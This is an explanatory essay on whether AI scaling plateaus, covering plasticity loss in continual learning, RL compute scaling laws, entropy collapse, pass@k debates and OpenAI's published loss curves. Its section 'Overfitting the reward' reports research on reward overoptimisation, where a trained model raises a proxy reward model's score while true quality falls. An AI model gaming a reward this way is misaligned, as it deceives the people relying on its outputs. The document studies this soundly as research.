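Rofin and colleagues describe an overtrained model as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones, so on this account it hasn't lost plasticity. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters each and found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of the original abilities, even among models that had learned the new data equally well. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds evidence that forgetting is involved. In its experiments on copies of OLMo-1B, overtraining did less damage when fine-tuning moved gradually from the pretraining data to the instructions, or mixed in old data throughout.

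Forgetting doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments in which they pretrained a model and then either enlarged it or trained it on a new subject such as code. They measured only how well it learned in the second stage. If D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second, the final loss was:

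L = E + A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−(α₂ − α₃·ln D₁))

The exponent on D₂ shrinks as D₁ grows, so each new token helps less. For example, if the exponent fell from 0.15 to 0.10 (invented values), ten times as much code would remove 21% of the loss above the floor instead of 29%. Longer pretraining also gives the model a better start, so it usually still helps. By the formula, longer pretraining raises the final loss only when ln D₂ is greater than α₁/α₃, meaning that the second stage is long enough for a model with less pretraining to overtake one with more.

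Liew and Kato saw the same pattern when they began the second stage from copies of the model saved before the learning rate dropped, so lowering the learning rate can't be the only reason a heavily trained model learns a new subject more slowly.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

Unlike these studies, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) followed language models through a long series of new subjects. It covered eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that represent tokens.

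Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting the cycle again with fresh samples of English. At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its held-out loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the main model. Training continued for up to 48 cycles.

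At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages had taught them something useful about text in general. All of them eventually started to get worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues defined the onset of plasticity loss as the point at which a model learned Vietnamese best, after smoothing out some of the noise. Counting each block of 5 billion tokens as one task, they fitted this formula to the onsets:

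T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of tasks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters. The table compares the formula with the measurements.

| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Measured onset (tokens) | Onset from the formula (tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
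| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

Overfitting on repeated text probably doesn't explain the decline. The training set for each language held 100 billion tokens, and even the largest model had trained on only about 75 billion in each language when its decline began. The learning rate also stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate didn't cause the decline.

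The effects were small. At their best, the 53-million-parameter model had improved on its own first result by about 0.5%, and the largest model by more than 1.5%. The decline afterwards was so slight that the choice of the preceding language could hide it. The 27-million-parameter model scored 2% worse on Vietnamese after Japanese than after English, so the researchers had to restrict their more detailed measurements to three languages with similar effects. A model can also still learn better than it did at first after its decline begins. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline after 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle.

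The researchers then trained the three smallest of these models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt changes in the training data. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first result. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure of 320 billion, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens instead of 40 billion.

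### What the formula implies for larger models

For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 28 million, and multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation for larger models gives:

| Parameters | Onset in tasks | Onset in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
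| 70 billion | 12,000 | 60 trillion | 860 |
| 1 trillion | 109,000 | 540 trillion | 540 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that the first two rows agree with Springer's results, since OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter models did not after 3 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if Springer's team was mostly measuring forgetting.

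The row for 70 billion parameters is much less certain, because that model would be over 200 times larger than the largest one tested. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10. Raising or lowering it by that much, while keeping the curve fixed at the middle of the data, puts the onset between about 28 and 130 trillion tokens. A straight line fits the eight measurements almost as well, explaining 89% of the variation compared with the curve's 90%, and puts the onset at 126 trillion. However, it was considerably worse at predicting models left out of the fit. The paper's main conclusion, that extra size delays the loss less and less, still requires an exponent below 1, and the estimate is less than two standard errors below 1.

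If the formula is roughly right, most large models finish pretraining well before the onset. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and its predicted onset is about 260 trillion. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is past its predicted onset of about 10 trillion. Meta still turned that model into a working assistant, so passing the onset doesn't seem to cause severe damage.

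Continual learning after release could use far more tokens, depending on their source. If a 70-billion-parameter model learned from 10 million tokens a day at one company, it would take over 16,000 years to reach 60 trillion. If it learned from as much text as OpenAI's models were reportedly writing in early 2024, it would take less than two years. These estimates assume that later training resembles pretraining. Many passes over small, unrelated tasks might do damage much sooner, as they did in Dohare's experiments.

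### Why no single cause explains it

One proposed cause is dormant units, which produce almost no output whatever the input. In many networks, a unit that always outputs zero gets no gradient, so training can't revive it. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to a quarter of the units became dormant. Hernandez-Garcia's team found that over 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model had become dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units didn't rise after the fifth cycle, even though that model's ability to learn kept falling.

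Growing weights are another possible cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effect of a training step depends on its size relative to the size of the weights, which is called the effective learning rate. With the training methods that language models generally use, doubling all the weights roughly halves this rate. As the weights grow, the network therefore makes smaller and smaller adjustments, even though the developer hasn't changed any settings. In the multilingual experiment, however, the average weight in the 106-million-parameter model shrank for 12 cycles after the model had begun to get worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 53-million-parameter model, the average weight grew during the first seven cycles, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese.

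The problem could also lie in the attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. A head can collapse and attend to only a few tokens, or it can spread its attention so evenly that it selects none. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. Heads with evenly spread attention became more common before the decline in the larger of these models, but only after it in the 12-million-parameter model.

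A network can score well on rank, a standard measure of network health, and still be unable to learn a particular task. Rank roughly counts how many independent distinctions a network makes among its inputs. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, constructed an example with nearly the highest possible rank. With 100 inputs, for instance, the network represents 98 separately and gives no internal response to the other two, so training doesn't change it if the new task depends only on those two.

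Wang and colleagues designed this example for their argument, and ordinary training may never produce such a network. But it shows that plasticity depends partly on the new task, so no measurement of the network alone can determine whether it will learn. They propose measuring how strong and consistent the training signal is on the new task. This measure was a better predictor of learning in small networks, but a developer needs examples of the task to calculate it.

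### How to keep a model able to learn

Plasticity loss is much milder if the data changes gradually. Liu and Mou trained a small network on images of digits with random labels, and replaced all the labels at each new task. Accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When they moved from the old labels to the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. In a text task, they got a similar result by gradually increasing the proportion of examples from the new task.

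They argue that the usual tests exaggerate the problem, because real data seldom changes so abruptly. For example, a word normally keeps its old meaning for a while after it gains a new one. This is a fair criticism of tasks with scrambled pixels or random labels. But gradual change doesn't always prevent plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia's team found some plasticity loss with a constant mixture of languages, and Dohare and colleagues found it in tiny networks whose inputs changed slowly.

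Developers can also use stronger weight decay, which reduces overfitting on repeated text too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The best weight decay for fine-tuning was always higher than the usual 0.1. On reasoning tasks, it was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140.

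Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss can therefore be a mistake. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay narrowed the generalisation gap, so in this case the models that overfitted less also learned better later. They caution that for very large models with very long training, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the extra plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia's team used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so stronger weight decay might delay the onset that their formula predicts.

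Some methods that reduce overfitting do not preserve plasticity. Dropout was effective at reducing overfitting to repeated text in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it made plasticity loss worse when Dohare and colleagues tried it on the scrambled digits.

A third approach is to raise the learning rate again when new data arrives. Lyle and colleagues repeated the warm-start experiment on CIFAR-10, training networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images and then on all of them. They kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate back to a high value at the start of the second stage. The networks that started with 10% of the images ended up doing as well as those that started with all of them. Raising the learning rate without limiting weight growth worked less well, because larger weights cancel part of the increase.

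The high learning rate has to be temporary. It lets a network overwrite old features that no longer help, but the network then needs smaller steps to refine the new ones. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the rate in systems learning to play Atari games, some systems became unstable, and the results were better when they stopped early in training. Raising the rate also conflicts with the advice from Rofin and colleagues, who found that a high rate during fine-tuning makes a language model forget more. A developer who raises the rate to help a model learn law would probably need replay to keep it from forgetting chemistry.

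The simplest remedy is to retrain the model from random weights on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way of adding a lot of new data, although it can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. A company that trains each new generation of models from scratch pays this anyway, so it only needs each model to stay able to learn new things until the next one replaces it.

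## Whether gains from reinforcement learning level off

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own training data by attempting tasks, so a shortage of human text need not stop it from improving.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the best human text will soon run out, that imitating people can't lead to discoveries nobody has made, and that experience will eventually supply far more data than people ever wrote. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with around 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

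The argument depends on tasks getting harder as the agent improves. Silver and Sutton say that a stronger agent will quickly outgrow any fixed method of generating data. The argument also depends on the reward measuring what people want. If experts judge an action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover strategies the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton would therefore reward measured results, such as a student's exam score or the strength of a new material. They acknowledge that earlier successes such as AlphaZero came from closed problems with exact rewards. Most jobs lack such rewards, and the results of a manager's decision may take years to appear.

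### An S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how performance grows with this kind of training. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going over them repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted this formula:

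R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on the held-out problems, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R₀ is 21%, A is 61%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The success rate is 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 53% after 4,000. Doubling the compute to 8,000 GPU-hours adds about 6 points, and another doubling adds only about 2.

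Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a single long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000, although forecasts from such curves are often unreliable. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 points either way.

The ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training method. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. This fixed a rounding problem that made the program generating answers and the program training on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Without the fix, a developer might have mistaken 52% for the limit of what the model could learn.

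Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling considerably. Larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 did too, although both slowed early progress. A much larger model had an even higher ceiling, and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. By contrast, generating answers and training on them at the same time mainly made training faster.

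These effects don't simply add up. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, undoing any one of them usually left the ceiling almost unchanged and mainly slowed training.

### Why a straight line fits just as well

Several studies from 2026 use a log-linear law instead, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + B·log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the success rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This law has no ceiling. The table compares the S-shaped example with a straight line fitted to its first three points.

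| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-shaped law | 29% | 41% | 53% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Log-linear law | 29% | 41% | 53% | 65% | 77% | 89% |

A developer who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell the two apart. The straight line can't continue forever either, because one more doubling would put it above a 100% success rate.

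Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, and each explained over 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau.

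A good log-linear fit is not evidence that the gains will continue. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose a log-linear fit because most of their runs ended long before any plateau. They had enough data to estimate a ceiling for only one model size.

### How pretraining affects the later gains

Shen and colleagues used chess to study how pretraining affects reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles with known solutions. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right.

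Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning compute considered and 0.99 with the most. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. As the total compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

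The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This is consistent with the finding that very long pretraining can make models harder to fine-tune, because the model was pretrained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the about 1,800 at which the plasticity formula predicts a decline for a model of this size.

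Progress in pretraining can therefore raise what reinforcement learning achieves later, even if the gains from each run level off.

### Loss of variety

Gains from reinforcement learning can level off because the model stops trying different things. Training makes successful choices more likely, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes, which narrows its choices further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop that leaves the model confident but no longer learning.

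Researchers measure the variety in a model's choices with entropy, the sum of −p·ln p over the options, where p is each option's probability. If a model uses one method 80% of the time and another 20%, the entropy is 0.50. It falls to 0.33 if rewards raise the common method's share to 90%, but rises to 0.61 if they instead raise the rare method's share to 30%. In practice, the model's successes mostly come from choices it already favours, so entropy usually falls.

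Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a law for the relationship between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b

When the entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. If a is 0.4 and b is 1, performance is 34% at an entropy of 0.5, 49% at 0.25 and 60% at zero. Cui and colleagues studied 11 open models and found that after a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

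This ceiling applies when training does nothing to preserve variety. Cui's team limited the updates that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, the better of their two methods raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8% to 52.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by only 2 points.

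Preserving variety doesn't guarantee further progress. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that allowing larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, a common remedy, prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Too much randomness can also obscure the training signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two depends heavily on the task. The law from Cui's team therefore describes a common way for training to stall, but not a general limit.

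*UloRL* (2025) offers an explanation that resembles overfitting, in which training keeps raising the probability of tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty. When the researchers excluded those tokens from training, entropy rose instead of falling.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Another possible limit is the pretrained model itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many tries at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

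Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

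Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 tries fell. The base model was already likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's entropy, recovered only part of the loss. Distillation from a stronger model did increase the range of problems solved.

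Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, it could still bring large gains. Yue and colleagues used the base model's success rate within 256 tries as an upper limit for the trained model's success rate on a single try. They compared six training methods, and the models trained with each one scored more than 40 points below that limit.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL, another 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues write that this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on the task. After they trained a model on mathematics, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries fell on a mathematics competition but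 rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies their model used before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

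The chess experiments show more directly what reinforcement learning changes, because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability to one of the top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones, which helps explain why success over many tries improved so little.

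Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. With enough tries, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so the base model's limit depends on how many tries it gets. A strategy that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts has little practical use, so making it reliable matters whether or not we call it a new ability. Yue et al. also used fairly small models and short training runs, and they suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might go further.

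### When problems stop teaching

Training can also stall because the problems have become too easy. Many methods compare a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

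A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 19% of cases, while one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 85% of cases. Khatri and colleagues therefore permanently removed problems once the model had solved them at least 90% of the time. In a direct comparison, this raised the performance ceiling.

So a plateau may mean only that the developer needs harder problems. In games such as chess, an agent that plays against itself automatically gets a stronger opponent as it improves. Mathematics and programming also offer plenty of harder problems, but in other fields someone has to create suitable tasks and find a way to score them.

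### Overfitting the reward

The mechanisms above mostly make performance level off, but if the reward is an imperfect measure of quality, further training can make the model worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this using reward models, which are models trained to score answers. They treated the scores from one large reward model as the true measure of quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained language models against a smaller reward model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the scores from the large one rose and then fell.

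For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true score with this formula:

true score = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and measures how far the model's behaviour has moved. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, then falls back to zero when d is about 12. This closely resembles ordinary overfitting, with the imitation's score in place of training performance.

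Checking answers with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but a model can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on 25 school problems that looked easy but that their trained model rarely solved. The model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 23 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain most of those successes.

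Developers sometimes also penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that this reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. In Yue's experiments, however, the penalty left success on one try about the same but greatly reduced success within 128 tries.

A model can also become too specialised in one collection of problems. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, performance on other tests stagnated early, even though it kept improving on held-out problems from the training collection. Larger batches avoided this, so the stagnation was not a fixed limit.

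### Learning from very few examples

In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a single problem to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6%. This matched the result of training on about 1,200 problems. Much of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, but they estimated that 8.6 points came from other improvements. The result is evidence against overfitting as the main limit, because if it were, training on one problem should teach a model almost nothing useful. One problem can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have already known most of what it needed.

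Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* when they fine-tuned models to imitate worked examples of reasoning, which developers often do before reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how often each example appeared. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

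| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, when fine-tuned with 128 passes over 400 examples than with one pass over 51,200. That much repetition would usually be disastrous in pretraining. The model trained on repeated examples was overfitting by the usual measure, because its loss on held-out examples rose while its training loss approached zero.

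One reason for the difference is that held-out loss measures how well a model predicts the wording of someone else's solution, and a model can get worse at this while getting better at solving problems in its own way. Repeating the data also taught the models to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit after one epoch, and 89% after 32 epochs. Since an unfinished answer can't score, this probably accounts for much of the improvement.

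Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, and better on the science test. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. They also consider another explanation, that the wrong answers came from harder problems and so gave the model more useful practice.

The gains from repetition stopped once the models could predict almost every token of their training examples, and the two Qwen models then got worse. The smaller Qwen model peaked at 8 epochs and had lost most of its improvement by 128 epochs.

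## Whether the newest large models show flattening

Most of the experiments on overfitting, storage and plasticity used models far smaller than commercial ones. Outsiders had to judge the largest models by rumours and test scores until OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in late 2026.

### The dispute of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December, he attributed this to scarce data, since computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He didn't claim that large models overfit because of their size.

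Laboratory leaders disputed that scaling was flattening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected scaling to continue. Neither published measurements at the time.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes Altman's warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks". The company instead emphasised its broader knowledge and more natural writing. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz judged it neither an impressive step nor an expensive, slow disappointment. He liked its verbal intelligence and detailed knowledge but advised against using it for reasoning or code.

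OpenAI's researchers judged GPT-4.5 differently, by its loss on the company's private code, because a model may already have seen public test questions during training, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. One of them called the internal codebase "a very good held out" in a discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. So OpenAI already had the evidence that could have informed the dispute, but outsiders didn't see it for almost two more years.

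Meanwhile, AI was improving quickly by other measures. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in its index of AI capabilities to early 2024, around the time people started saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Capabilities could have improved faster even if pretraining had stalled, since reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

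### What OpenAI's figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out code. The table gives some of these figures, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
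| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, GPT-4 gave it 40%, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

The sceptics of 2024 were partly right. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Anyone who had seen only the ordinary releases from those years could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached a ceiling.

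But GPT-4.5 doesn't fit that conclusion, because it was much larger than GPT-4o and had a clearly lower loss. OpenAI then went back to base models with a loss close to GPT-4's. Larger models cost more to run, and reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve smaller ones. The flat stretch therefore seems to reflect which models OpenAI chose to build and sell, so it isn't evidence that a larger model would have brought no gain.

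GPT-4.5 also illustrates how misleading an estimated floor can be. According to the discussion Lockwood quotes, OpenAI raised the version number by one for each 100-fold increase in scale, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about tenfold. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, and that 100 times the compute halves the loss above the floor, as the Chinchilla law implies. The fall from 0.91 to 0.876 would then put the floor at about 0.79. Both of the November 2026 models are below that. The forecaster would have been wrong about the exponent, the compute or both, and could not have detected the error from the two measurements.

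### Did progress really speed up sevenfold?

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR later widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

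A fitted break so close to the end of the data is somewhat suspect, for the same reason as a sigmoid that bends just before the present. But the low losses of the newest models are measurements that don't depend on where anyone puts the break.

The size of the speed-up depends much more on which models are compared. GPT-4.5 was 0.114 below GPT-3.5, an improvement that took a little over two years. GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.115 below GPT-4.5, which took 21 months. By this measure, progress was only slightly faster in the second period. These three points are hand-picked, and much of each improvement came in a short burst, but they show that the sevenfold figure depends heavily on the smaller base models OpenAI released in between.

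In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a fairly ordinary explanation of this pattern, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs in quick succession.

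gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's post for leaving it out. That criticism seems fair. A company that stops improving its base models for two years and then resumes will show a sharp break even if the underlying research never sped up.

Loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If this explanation is right, progress should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog of improvements runs out. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches between 0.68 and 0.70. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at METR's faster rate, nine or ten months at the average rate since GPT-4, and about a year and a half at METR's slower rate. The losses of models trained in 2027 should therefore help show how much of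 the speed-up came from catching up.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised two doubts about OpenAI's chart. One is that its shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. Noise from the small held-out set could make it hard to compare models with similar losses, such as GPT-4o and o3, but it less convincingly explains a fall in loss of more than 0.1.

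Ord's other doubt is that recent models, which train on more code, might be getting better at predicting code without getting better at predicting text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this on the base models of 19 publicly available reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material that postdates their training data. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

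This makes it less likely that OpenAI's models improved only on code, but they may still have improved more on code than on other text. A strong correlation across 19 models from different developers could hold even if one developer put unusual effort into code. The results could also be biased if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in the test set, because later models trained on similar output might predict that code especially well.

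A change of tokenizer may have made OpenAI's flat stretch in the earlier part of the chart look flatter than it was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one, and Mowshowitz says it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the switch. If the newer tokenizer's tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 with the old tokenizer, an improvement on GPT-4 that the uncorrected chart would hide. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI switched again.

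Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with how much a model has learned. Kaplan points out that a developer can raise a model's measured loss by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or by training partly on a different objective, without making the finished model worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

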